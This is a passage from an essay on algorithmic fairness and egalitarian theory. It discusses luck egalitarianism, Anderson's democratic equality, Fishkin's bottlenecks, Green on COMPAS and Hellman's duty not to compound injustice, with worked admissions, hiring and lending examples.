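where Q(x) is the rank of the value x within group s. Suppose that studying 3 hours instead of 2 takes a pupil at a good school from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and a pupil at a bad school from the 50th to the 90th. The extra hour then counts as an effort of 0.1 for the first pupil and 0.4 for the second. In the simulation, people look for someone with a better prediction whom they could imitate. They do so if the improvement in their own prediction is worth more than the effort.

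Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi applied this to a data set of secondary school students and measured how far apart the qualifications of male and female students moved. By one measure, training the predictive model with a weak fairness constraint made the groups less separate, but a strong constraint made them more separate than at the start. By another measure, the constraint made little difference. They explain these results by two opposing effects. Students who get a better prediction because of the constraint have less reason to improve, but they also become role models for others in their group.

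In this framework, how unfair a model looks can depend on how large an improvement people want. By one measure of the effort they need, changing the size of that improvement made the same linear model unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair.

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi used data on real students but simulated their responses, and they called for experiments on whether people behave this way. The measure of effort also has the same problem as the rank rule with groups whose members simply care less about studying.

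### Fair decisions that add up to an unfair result

Decisions that are each fair can together produce an unfair result, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study this mainly for individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar in the respects that matter for the task.

Online advertising provides a simple case. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with a probability of 50%. A seller of household goods bids for the same space with a probability of 80% for the first person and 20% for the second, and always outbids the employer. Their chances of seeing the job advertisement are

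First person: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%

Second person: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%

The employer treated them identically, and the seller had an ordinary commercial reason for treating them differently. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this kind of failure is possible for any two tasks that distinguish between people, however the website settles competing bids. It also happens in practice. In a field study they cite, by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, an advertisement intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the attention of certain groups.

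The obvious repair, bidding more for all women, can hide the problem. If the seller is mainly pursuing new mothers, the employer can equalize its figures for men and women by reaching more women who are not new mothers, while still missing those who are. The employer's data probably don't record who has children, so its own fairness test can't detect this. Dwork and Ilvento's solution is for the website to pick one advertiser at random for each person and apply only that advertiser's rule. This preserves fairness, but people see fewer advertisements.

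*Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows that small departures from equal opportunity multiply when selection happens in stages. If qualified members of one group are 90% as likely as other qualified applicants to get an interview, and 90% as likely to get the job once interviewed, they are 81% as likely to get the job overall.

Unfair stages can also cancel out. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) gives an example in which people must pass two tests to get an interview. Qualified people in one group have a 75% chance of passing the first test and a 50% chance of passing the second, while these figures are reversed for the other group. Each test is unfair by itself, so an auditor who checked only one would condemn the process, even though qualified people in both groups have the same 37.5% chance of an interview.

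Blum and colleagues then ask how a firm can equalize these chances while wasting as few interviews as possible. In another of their examples, every qualified member of group A passes a test, but only 80% of qualified members of group B do. Unqualified people in both groups pass half the time. The firm could give every qualified person an interview by interviewing everyone from group B and only those who passed from group A. It is more efficient to interview only people who passed and to turn away a random fifth of those in group A, though nobody in group B gains from this. The fairness requirement therefore permits the levelling down that critics of equality complain about.

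### A balanced shortlist

The admissions example shows how a later stage can undo an earlier one. The university admits 400 students from each group, using cut-offs of 64 for group A and 84 for group B. Suppose it also runs an honours programme with 400 places for the students with the highest entry scores. The admitted students from group A scored between 64 and 80, and those from group B scored between 84 and 100, so all 400 honours places go to group B.

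| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the university | 400 | 400 |
| Honours places, if awarded by entry score | 0 | 400 |
| Honours places, if awarded for something unrelated to entry scores | About 200 | About 200 |

The last row assumes that the other quality is equally common in both groups. The honours programme does not use group membership, and its scores are accurate. It still removes every group A student, because it selects by the same measure that the first stage had corrected.

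In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) find, both theoretically and empirically, that shortlists with equal numbers of men and women don't necessarily lead to more diverse hires, even if the managers who make the final choice are unbiased. The more closely the algorithm's criteria match the managers', the less diverse the hires are. Training an algorithm to imitate managers, which is the usual aim, therefore looks like a mistake for an employer that wants the shortlist to increase diversity.

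The rank rule can also fail to prevent large differences between groups in the risk of ending up with nothing. Suppose there are two scholarships, and each goes to the top half of each group. In group A the same people rank in the top half for both scholarships, while in group B the two rankings are unrelated. Half of group A then gets nothing, compared with a quarter of group B, even though each scholarship satisfies the rule and the groups receive the same total.

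### Helping the worst off, one decision at a time

Rawls's difference principle has a similar problem. Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that applying the principle to each decision separately does not guarantee that society as a whole will satisfy it.

In a simple example, two funds each divide money between Ann and Ben. The first can give them 3 each, or 2 to Ann and 8 to Ben. The second can give them 3 each, or 8 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Each fund considers only its own decision and chooses equal shares, because the unequal option would leave one person with 2 instead of 3. Ann and Ben end up with 6 each, but they would have had 10 each if both funds had chosen the unequal option.

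This matters for Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues' measure of fairness, which is based on how the worst-off group fares under a single model. Two models could each pass that test while leaving both groups with less than they might have had. The objection doesn't apply to Rawls, because he meant the difference principle for a society's main institutions taken together. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, likewise argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

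This example is less of a problem for luck egalitarians, because they can compare what Ann and Ben have in total. But neither fund knows that total. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* extends the point to networks, where decisions about one set of people affect others who never applied. For instance, a navigation app that optimizes traffic can divert customers away from a neighbourhood's shops.

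### Evidence from the unemployed

Most of these results are about what could happen. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) is the most detailed study with real records. It uses data on about 100,000 people registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Long-term unemployment was more common among women (43.6%) than men (39.7%), and much more common among foreigners (51.5%) than Swiss citizens (35.7%).

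Employment services in several countries predict who will be out of work for a long time, but they use the predictions differently. The service in Flanders contacts the people at highest risk first. Austria's planned policy would concentrate help on people with middling job prospects, on the theory that help does too little for people with very poor ones. The same prediction error could therefore get someone more help in one place and less in the other. This is a good reason to find out how a prediction is used before calling it fair or unfair.

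Zezulka and Genin simulated both kinds of policy and measured their effect on the gap between women and men. When they required the risk predictions to satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity, the policies became less effective at both reducing long-term unemployment and closing the gap. Statistical parity has this effect because it requires the scores to have the same distribution for both sexes, even though women are at higher risk. A service that helps the people with the highest scores will then overlook some of the women it was meant to reach.

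This is the clearest case so far in which a test of predictions works against the people it should protect, but it is a simulation. The jobseekers and their outcomes were real, but no employment service had adopted these policies, and the results depend on estimates of how well each programme works for different people. Zezulka and Genin don't claim that fairness constraints always make things worse. They advise forecasting a model's effect on people's lives before using it, and comparing that forecast with the existing situation.

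A model can also pass a fairness test before it goes into use and fail the same test afterward. Zezulka and Genin cite a 2022 proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a model which satisfies equalized odds during training will violate it once its predictions begin to influence decisions. This could happen if a university predicted which students would drop out and gave them tutors. Some of those students would then finish, so the predictions about them would be wrong, and more often in whichever group the tutoring helped most.

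None of these studies follows real people for years after a lender, employer or university changes its decision rule. Bakker and colleagues' research on families who moved comes closest, but it doesn't show how much one lender's rule could change a child's surroundings.

Another policy in the Swiss simulations reduced both long-term unemployment and the gap between women and men. It assigned programmes by predicting how much each one would help each person, rather than who was at risk. Someone at high risk may gain nothing from a workshop on writing CVs, while someone at lower risk may need only that. Research in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany has found that employment services assign people to programmes about as well as chance would, so they could improve a lot before having to choose between fairness and lower unemployment.

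## Critics who look to social standing and the structure of opportunity

An employment service that can predict how much each programme would help each person still has to decide what it owes someone who turned down work or gave up a job to look after a sick parent. A luck egalitarian would ask how far these people are responsible for their position. Relational egalitarians think this is the wrong question. They think equality means people relating to one another as equals, and a society can fail at that no matter how well it measures luck. Critics who follow Joseph Fishkin worry more about how much depends on a contest than about who wins it.

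### Anderson on imprudence, care and pity

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argued that luck egalitarians had misunderstood the purpose of equality. Political movements for equality have opposed hierarchies such as racism, sexism and caste in order to end oppression, not to make up for bad luck. On her view, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other could accept. Money and other goods matter mainly for their effect on such relationships.

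Anderson's best-known cases are about people whose choices turned out badly. In one, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and crashes. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which she takes from the philosopher Eric Rakowski, paramedics who left him to die would do him no injustice. If he survived but lost his sight, the post office could turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind. The cost alone would stop any state from running such a system, but Anderson replies that cost has nothing to do with whether the theory is right about justice.

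Prudent people can fare just as badly. After a run of bad luck, a parent may drop an insurance policy to pay for food, and then need the insurance.

People who care for children or sick relatives earn no wage for it, and almost all of them are women. Many depend on a partner's income, which leaves them open to exploitation and violence. They chose this work, often out of duty, so a theory that lets people bear the consequences of their choices offers them little. Anderson calls this egalitarianism for egoists. Everyone needs care at some point, so a society where everybody avoided giving it could not survive.

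Anderson also objects that luck egalitarianism demeans the people it does help. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends out compensation cheques with explanatory letters. To people with few talents, the board writes that they have little to offer, so the productive will share what their own superior abilities have earned. Leaving out the letter would not answer the objection, because the board would still be paying the recipients on the ground that they are inferior.

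Officials would also have to judge people's conduct. To decide whether a veteran with lung cancer deserves free treatment, they would ask whether he should have resisted cigarettes in the army, given the stress of combat and the pressure from other soldiers, and whether he had a fair chance to quit afterwards.

Anderson's alternative, "democratic equality", guarantees everyone lifelong access to what they need to function as human beings, take part in economic and social life, and have a say in politics. Beyond that, people are responsible for their own lives. She also complains that luck egalitarians examine people's choices but neglect the institutions that produced the options, even though a free choice from a bad set of options does not justify the set.

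### Luck egalitarian replies

Arneson (1999) conceded that these criticisms made good points against several views, including some of his own. He responded with a theory in which responsibility affects the strength of a person's claim but never cancels it. A benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is, and for somewhat more if the recipient is not to blame. Suppose helping a dying person counts ten times as much as helping a comfortable one, and fault halves a claim. The negligent driver's claim would still be five times as strong as the comfortable person's. The theory is concerned with how badly a life is going rather than how it compares with other lives, so Arneson sees no reason to associate it with pity or envy.

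To show that responsibility should count for something, he describes a rescue team that can save only one of three parties:

- schoolchildren caught in a blizzard that nobody expected
- experienced climbers who chose a dangerous route
- drunken hikers who ignored the rangers' warnings

The risks to the team are the same, and the park is about to close, so the decision can't influence future visitors. Arneson thinks the climbers and hikers obviously have weaker claims than the children.

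In a reply to her critics later that year, Anderson (1999) agreed that the team should save the children, mainly because adults have special duties to them. She also accepted that people who followed the rules could be rescued before people who had abused them. But if there were enough rescuers, she would save everyone and fine the reckless afterwards. She would not let hospitals ration organs by merit, because gravely ill people would then have to compete over whether smoking is worse than never exercising.

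Anderson welcomed Arneson's softer theory as an improvement but asked how far it would let people fall, which he had not specified because he left the weights open. Her own answer was that nobody should fall so far that they can no longer stand as an equal. Arneson fairly asks in return why how people fare should stop mattering to justice once everyone is above that level. If a tax reform sets the interests of the very rich against those of people just above the threshold, he would favour the latter, and he thinks Anderson's democratic equality gives no reason to favour either group. Anderson partly denied this, because great wealth can buy political influence.

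The carers need a different reply, since giving them a slightly weaker claim would still penalise them for doing something good. A doctor who volunteers in an epidemic and catches the disease raises the same problem. Thaysen and Albertsen (2016), in *When bad things happen to good people*, distinguish between creating a disadvantage and distributing one, and hold people responsible only for the disadvantages they create. The doctor did not create the epidemic, and by volunteering she took on a risk that would otherwise have fallen on her patients. The distinction also seems to cover a daughter who looks after a sick parent, because somebody had to bear the burden of care. It works less well for parents, since Rakowski would say they created the need for care by having a child.

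*Luck Egalitarianism without Moral Tyranny* counts Thaysen and Albertsen among several luck egalitarians who reject the dominant view of when people are responsible for being worse off. Christiano (1999) argued that luck egalitarians need not accept Anderson's description of their position, and Carl Knight maintains that none of her arguments challenges the commitment to combating unchosen inequality. Knight seems right about the driver and the carers, whose treatment depends on an especially strict view of choice. The objection about pity is harder to answer, because it applies to any scheme that makes people prove a personal deficiency before they get help.

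Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another luck egalitarian, has explored reconciling the two views by treating social standing as a good that people can have more or less of. Being looked down on for one's race would then be bad luck of the kind that justice should remove. The views would still differ, because a luck egalitarian who treated standing like other goods could let people lose it through their own choices, whereas Anderson would allow this only in special cases, such as punishment for a crime.

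### When the classifier is right

In the admissions example, the common cut-off of 74 relies on scores that are accurate for everybody. A luck egalitarian objects that the applicants in group A did not choose the schools that lowered their scores by 20 points. Under democratic equality, a rejection is not unjust in itself, because people can stand as equals without a degree. The cut-off would be unjust in a society where people needed a degree to earn a decent income or have a political voice. Group B gets 650 of the 800 places, so group A would then become something like a lower caste. On this view, an accurate classifier could be acceptable in one society and unjust in another.

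The two views also disagree about the remedy. Anderson criticised the rank rule in a footnote about two people with lung cancer, one who had smoked for 8 years and one for 25. If each had smoked for the median time for their type, Roemer would give them equal claims to assistance with the costs. She objected that Roemer ignores the message a state sends when it holds different classes of citizens to different standards of responsible behaviour. An applicant from group A who gets in with a 65, ahead of someone from group B with an 83, might likewise conclude that the university expects less of people like her.

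The university could answer that the adjustment is a judgement on the schools, not on their pupils. That would be true in the example, where everyone knows what caused the gap, but less reassuring in a real case where people disagreed about the cause.

Adjusting for each applicant's own history would avoid a separate standard for the group, but it would require private information. The applicant whose mother was ill for years would have to tell the university and perhaps supply proof. Anderson warns that such a system gives people an incentive to present themselves as helpless. She therefore objects to both ways a university could correct for luck, generalising about groups and questioning individuals.

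### Fishkin's bottlenecks

Fishkin thinks that even a perfectly fair contest can leave people without real opportunity. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this in *Algorithmic Pluralism* by adapting Williams's warrior society. In their version, every child attends a warrior academy from birth and gets the same training. A child with a gift for scholarship or craftwork still has only one way to succeed, and will probably fail at it. A luck egalitarian might compensate this child for lacking a warrior's talents. Fishkin would rather the society also rewarded scribes and craftspeople, and had more than one way to find out who would make a good warrior.

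Fishkin calls a narrow point like the warrior test a bottleneck, and assesses its severity and its legitimacy. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects, and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference. Legitimacy depends on how well the people who use it can justify it. A credit score is a mild bottleneck if one lender uses it, but a severe one if landlords and employers also rely on it, however accurate it is. Jain and colleagues follow Fishkin in arguing that a bottleneck can be severe enough to justify intervention even when it is legitimate.

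In the admissions example, the common cut-off of 74 leaves 850 applicants from group A and 350 from group B without a place. Suppose that employers open another path by offering 600 apprenticeships that lead to equally good careers, and choose among the rejected applicants by a practical test on which both groups do equally well. Half of each group's rejected applicants then get an apprenticeship.

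| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| University place | 150 | 650 |
| Apprenticeship | 425 | 175 |
| Neither | 425 | 175 |

The apprenticeships cut the gap between the groups in the share of people with a good path from 50 percentage points to 25. The separate cut-offs of 64 and 84 would have removed the gap, but only by taking 250 places from group B, and 1,200 people would still have had no good path. With the apprenticeships, nobody loses a place and only 600 people have no good path. But someone has to create 600 good careers, which is much harder than changing a cut-off.

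### Employers that share a model

Automated hiring can create a single bottleneck for applicants to many employers. Jain and colleagues cite 2020 figures showing that over 30% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same résumé-screening service.

To see why this might matter, suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five employers, each of which interviews 300 of them. The table compares employers whose judgements are unrelated with employers who all use the same model and cut-off.

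| | Unrelated judgements | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews offered | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| People with at least one interview | 832 | 300 |
| People rejected by all five | 168 | 700 |

In both cases, each employer rejects 70% of applicants and could have the same error rates for every group, so a fairness test of any one employer would miss the difference between the cases. Both cases are extremes, since employers who work separately still tend to look for similar things.

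The adoption figures do not measure how close real hiring comes to the right-hand column, because a vendor may build a separate model for each client, and two clients may set different cut-offs. A 2023 analysis by Connor Toups and colleagues found homogeneous outcomes among machine-learning systems in actual use, but it did not measure how often employers with the same vendor reject the same people. The claim that sharing a model locks many people out of work is therefore plausible but unproven.

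Employers may have their own reason to avoid sharing an algorithm. Jain and colleagues report a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring, even if it is more accurate than what any one firm would use alone. When two firms use the same ranking, the second to hire gets whoever is left. If the second firm made its own assessment, it might spot a strong candidate whom the first had overlooked.

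Jain and colleagues call their goal "algorithmic pluralism", a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. It doesn't require every firm to buy different software. They imagine a society in which one algorithm decides everything, but rewards 99% of people and excludes a different 1% each year. Everyone there gets repeated chances, even though there is only one model and one set of criteria. Using ten different models would not help people whom all ten rejected.

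The example resembles Barry's nurses, who gave all babies the same prospects by shuffling them at birth. The important difference is that the nurses' lottery happens once and settles a whole life, while this one is repeated every year.

Jain and colleagues want regulators to find out which applicants are rejected everywhere, since no firm can see its competitors' decisions. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which an employer risks a discrimination case if it selects one protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. This rule would not protect people with résumé gaps from raising children, unless the gaps also produced a large enough difference between protected groups. Anderson's carers could therefore lose their income while providing care and then lose access to jobs afterwards.

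### Green on courts and perfect prediction

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, combines the two criticisms. He calls it "formal algorithmic fairness" to judge an algorithm only by a decision's inputs and outputs. He proposes two kinds of reform instead. The first, drawn from Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, reduces the disparities that people bring to the decision. The second, drawn from Fishkin, reduces what people lose when the decision goes against them. For college admissions, this would mean funding schools more equally and creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

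Green's main case is COMPAS, a tool that courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. He argues that equalizing its error rates would not be enough, and asks what would happen if the tool never made a mistake.

A tool that predicted perfectly would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive value parity. In the Florida data, where recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39%, it would label 510 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 390 of every 1,000 white defendants high risk. If judges detained everyone with that label, they would jail 120 more Black defendants than white defendants per 1,000 in each group. People who spend time in jail before trial are more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later. Green holds that discrimination created the conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk, so even a perfect tool that appeared fair by both measures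 would punish them for an injustice they had suffered.

Whether this would deepen inequality depends on the alternative. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS gave a medium or high risk score to about 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. A perfect tool would cut that gap from 24 percentage points to 12, and no judge who followed it would jail someone who was not going to reoffend. It would improve on COMPAS, but it would still widen the gap in freedom and future employment compared with a policy that released the same people or helped them. Green wants courts to consider those policies too.

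He gives some evidence that they could work. Several places have stopped seeking detention for people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. Places that try this may differ from places that don't, so this doesn't prove that the policy would be safe everywhere. Will Dobbie and colleagues found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect on future crime.

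An accurate prediction could then be used to direct help. If a high-risk label led to help with housing or treatment instead of detention, the same 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants would receive that help. Green also suggests using algorithms to clear old criminal records and document discriminatory policing.

The word "escape" in his title is a slight overstatement. Equalized odds and predictive value parity will conflict in any imperfect tool as long as base rates differ between groups. Better schools and housing might eventually bring the rates together, and less severe consequences would make the conflict matter less, but a judge who has to decide about a defendant today can't wait for either change.

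A luck egalitarian would share much of the objection to the perfect tool, since nobody chooses to grow up in a high-crime neighbourhood, but would also have to work out how far each defendant is responsible for reoffending. Green avoids that problem because his case against detention is based on its effects on people and on the racial hierarchy around them.

### Injustice without a culprit

In the pretrial case, a court could at least change its own policy. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, describes a case in which the decision-maker's rule matters little. Mandy is a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's growth has pushed up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan allocated by the same company's algorithm. The company's ethicists have made the algorithm satisfy a measure of equal opportunity,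 and Mandy gets the largest loan available. She still can't afford to live in the city, and now she is in debt.

A measure of how loans affect borrowers, like the one Liu and colleagues used for credit scores, might have shown that this loan would hurt Mandy. The lender could then have refused it, but she would still have had nowhere to live.

Kasirzadeh draws on Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice. It exists when social processes put large groups at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities, even though most participants follow accepted rules. Mandy's landlord and the company's well-paid staff may be acting legally. Looking for someone to blame therefore achieves little, so Young asks what each participant should do from now on. That depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest is in changing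 it, and whether they can organise with others.

By this standard the company has a large responsibility, and its software engineers have a smaller one, as employees and as citizens. The four considerations are a sensible way to decide who should act first, but they don't determine how much each should do, such as whether the company should pay for 50 homes or 5,000, or whether an engineer may keep working on the loan model in the meantime. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to make the idea of structural injustice more precise and work out how to weigh its demands against others.

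### Whether a developer could use these ideas

None of these critics offers a number that a developer could check before releasing a model. Green acknowledges that his method is not a precise roadmap. The developer first asks whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision would make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the developer can use the ordinary fairness measures. Otherwise, the developer should look for reforms before or after the decision, and only then consider whether an algorithm would help.

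People will disagree about the answers. Green observes that defenders of the formal approach tend to answer no even for pretrial detention, and he wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say. Giving them a say shifts the dispute to who gets to answer but doesn't settle it. Still, his method can lead to the conclusion that nobody should build the model, whereas a fairness measure can only be used to compare models already proposed.

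Fishkin's idea of severity is easier to measure, since one could count the people whom every employer rejects, but no single developer has the data.

Anderson's view is the hardest to turn into a test. In her reply to critics, she explained that equality limits the reasons for which a state may act. Segregating schools by race would be wrong even if Black pupils were so resilient that it did them no harm, because it brands them as inferior. Separating pupils by race during an epidemic deadly to only one race would be acceptable, because the aim would be to save lives. A trained model has no contempt for anyone, so a developer would need some other way to apply this limit.

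*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, describes a test that comes closer to this than comparing outcomes does. The test calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates.

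In the admissions example, however, one could guess from the scores which group 75% of applicants belong to, because everyone below 60 is in group A and everyone above 80 is in group B. A model that passed on the scores would fail the test, although it would apply the same rule to every applicant. The test can't distinguish an insulting reason from the effects of a bad school. To learn the reasons, one would have to ask the people who chose what the model predicts and what happens to the applicants it rejects.

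The thesis also criticises fairness research for treating people as isolated data points, but it uses "structural" to mean networks, rankings and other settings where people's outcomes depend on one another. A method designed for such settings could make a ranking fairer without widening any bottleneck.

### How much a luck egalitarian could accept

A luck egalitarian could support most of the reforms these critics want. Better schools remove a cause of unchosen disadvantage, and well-paid jobs that don't require a degree reduce what unlucky people lose. Neither reform requires an official to judge how hard anyone tried. Arneson allowed that democratic equality might be a reasonably good way to achieve his own aims in modern conditions, and Anderson saw some potential for the two views to converge. A luck egalitarian could also support spreading rejections among more people, because being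 turned away by every employer closes many branches at once on a decision tree like the ones Arneson used in 1989.

Democratic equality and luck egalitarianism differ over inequality among people who are doing reasonably well. Jeremy got into Oxford and Jason did not, and Jeremy ended up much richer although both worked equally hard all their lives. If Jason still has a comfortable life and an equal voice, he has no obvious complaint under democratic equality. Anderson sees no compelling reason to worry about the gap between the prosperous middle class and the super-rich, provided the rich don't use their money to undermine democracy or oppress people. Many luck egalitarians would say that Jason has suffered an injustice, even if a fairly minor one.

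Fishkin and luck egalitarians also differ about people who waste their chances. Fishkin would want a path to remain open to someone who turned down a degree at 18 and an apprenticeship at 25. A strict luck egalitarian could let that person bear the consequences, though Fleurbaey, with his principle of fresh starts, would not.

A luck egalitarian can also object to reforms that satisfy the structural critics. The apprenticeships in the admissions example raise the number of people in group A with a good path from 150 to 575 and leave nobody worse off. But 42.5% of group A still ends up with neither a degree nor an apprenticeship, compared with 17.5% of group B, and all of that difference comes from schools the applicants did not choose.

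## What one decision-maker can be held to

The university did not run the schools that held back group A, and neither did the employers who created the apprenticeships. A luck egalitarian can call the remaining gap unjust without deciding which of them, if any, has to close it. *Egalitarian justice and machine learning* (Binns, 2021) asks whether principles meant for a whole political system should become constraints on a classifier. If not, judging each decision on its own is a sensible division of labour.

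### The case for judging decisions singly

Rawls thought that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions. If so, a government can correct for bad luck through schools, taxes and benefits, while a lender or a university follows simple rules that everyone can know in advance. The government is in a better position to help because it can fund a bad school properly, which also helps pupils who would never have applied to university, whereas a university can only choose among its applicants.

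A single decision-maker also controls very little. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton point out that a statistical measure of fairness involves people's features, their group, their outcomes and the predictions about them, and that the decision-maker controls only the predictions. They read the impossibility theorem as showing that no decision-maker can end every disparity at once by its own actions. It would therefore be unfair to blame a lender for failing to do so.

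Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks note in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* that a lender may wait decades to learn whether a borrower repays in full, and never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. An employer that wanted to compensate for family background would need to know about its applicants' pasts and what other employers and colleges were doing. The social theorist Jon Elster concluded from problems like these that people should judge institutions by their procedures. An institution should remove the prejudices and errors it knows about and then, in his words, "let the chips fall where they may". He also warned that anyone with a favourite policy can search among causal models for one that supports it.

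Eidelson (2021) also argues, in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, that people who are very badly off seldom have qualifications close to an employer's cut-off, so lowering it rarely helps them. The employer might do more good by hiring as it likes and giving them the money it saves. This argument defends ordinary hiring only if somebody actually gives them the money.

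### Two corrections for one disadvantage

Institutions that each correct for bad luck can also, together, correct too much. In the admissions example, suppose the national exam board knows about group A's bad schools and adds 20 points to the group's scores before sending them out. Scores in both groups now run from 60 to 100. The university doesn't know about the added points and still sets a cut-off 20 points lower for group A. To fill 800 places, it sets the cut-offs at 74 for group A and 94 for the other group.

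| | Admitted from group A | Admitted from group B | Would finish, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 150 | 650 | 681 |
| One correction | 400 | 400 | 656 |
| Two corrections | 650 | 150 | 581 |

The second correction exactly reverses the original inequality. Applicants from group B now lose places because they went to good schools, which they didn't choose either, so a luck egalitarian has to object. Each institution could defend its own rule, and testing either one alone would not reveal the mistake.

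More than one institution can still be right to correct for the same disadvantage, because how much each should correct depends on how much of the disadvantage remains. When the honours programme excluded everyone from group A, the university had admitted these students but had not restored the 20 points they had lost, so a lower honours cut-off would not have counted the same loss twice. If a year of tutoring had restored 15 of those points, the honours programme should have adjusted by 5.

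Too little correction may be the more common problem, since many institutions make none. Fazelpour and colleagues describe a simulation by Jessica Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton in which only some employers hire at equal rates from two groups. Under one version of the policy, the benefit to the disadvantaged group falls quickly as employers opt out. When half of them take part, the group gets less than half the benefit it would if all did.

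Employers with the policy may not even look fairer than the rest. Suppose that 800 disadvantaged applicants apply to employers with the policy and 200 apply to the others, because applicants have heard where they have a chance. If the employers with the policy hire 160 and the others hire 40, both groups have hired 20%. The simulation produced this kind of result, and the workforce also became segregated because disadvantaged applicants gathered at the employers with the policy.

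### A duty not to compound injustice

In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), the law professor Deborah Hellman proposes a duty that a single decision-maker could carry out without repairing the past. She took the idea from a 1969 case in which an American appeals court prohibited a company's seniority system. The system kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs by rewarding years in positions that the company had once reserved for white workers.

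Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, sets two conditions for compounding an injustice. The decision-maker must take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for what it does, and its action must make the harm worse or more lasting. She gives three main cases:

- Amy's partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die within the year. A life insurer charges her more for that reason.
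- Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded. An employer turns her down because she lacks the skills it wants.
- Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him by race. A lender stops using income and looks at credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination has probably damaged all of these as well.

All three decisions may rest on accurate data. Hellman separates these cases from those in which injustice makes the data wrong, as when prejudiced managers give good workers bad reviews. Better data would solve the problem only where the data is wrong. A more powerful model may find more ways to pick up the effects of past discrimination, as it does with Darnell.

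Other reasons can outweigh the duty. Hellman thinks it is strong enough to protect Amy but accepts that in hiring and lending it may help only people who just miss the cut-off. If the university treated the duty as worth 4 points, the cut-offs would be 72 for group A and 76 for group B. Group A would get 200 places, only 50 more than with no correction.

Competition can make even a modest duty hard to carry out. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Insuring each of the 50 who have suffered abuse costs $600 a year, and insuring each of the others costs $300. The insurer could cover its costs by charging everyone $315. But a rival could then offer $300 to the other 950, and the first insurer would be left with 50 customers who each cost it nearly twice what they pay. Hellman therefore suggests that the insurer may need a law before it can carry out its duty to charge the right price. She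 cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

Hellman's duty is narrower than luck egalitarianism because it covers wrongs and not mere misfortune. The applicant whose mother was ill for years has no claim under it, though Hellman is open to extending it. But the duty is less likely to lead to overcorrection. Once the exam board has put back the missing 20 points, a rejection no longer relies on the effects of the bad school, so the duty gives the university no reason to add more.

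### Whether the employer is implicated

Eidelson doubts that Aliyah's employer does anything wrong by compounding injustice. The employer would want skilled workers even in a perfectly just world, and it doesn't care how anyone came to lack skills. He compares the employer to a prison service that grants early release based on a personality test. Some prisoners do badly on the test because they were abused as children, but the service cares only whether they are violent. In his view, the service owes them what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, blameless and dangerous.

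Eidelson thinks Amy's case seems worse for other reasons. She is already badly off through no fault of her own, and an insurer that treats abuse as one more variable may appear to accept the abuse. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, likewise argues that some of the duty's appeal comes from a different duty. Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

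Eidelson's own objection to accurate prediction concerns its future effects. When resources and opportunities are correlated with a visible trait such as race, employers learn to use the trait as a sign of ability, members of the disadvantaged group have less reason to acquire skills, and their families and neighbours have fewer contacts to offer them. A rule that picks the best candidates keeps this pattern going. The argument would apply even if the pattern had arisen innocently, and it would support a strict lending rule if looser lending led to many bankruptcies.

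The dispute about whether the employer is implicated matters less to a luck egalitarian than to Hellman, because Aliyah is worse off through bad luck whether or not the employer has made the state's wrong its own. But the dispute does affect who has to remedy her disadvantage. If Eidelson is right, her complaint about the school is against the state, and the employer's reason to help comes from how its hiring affects society.

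### Causes, responsibilities and effects

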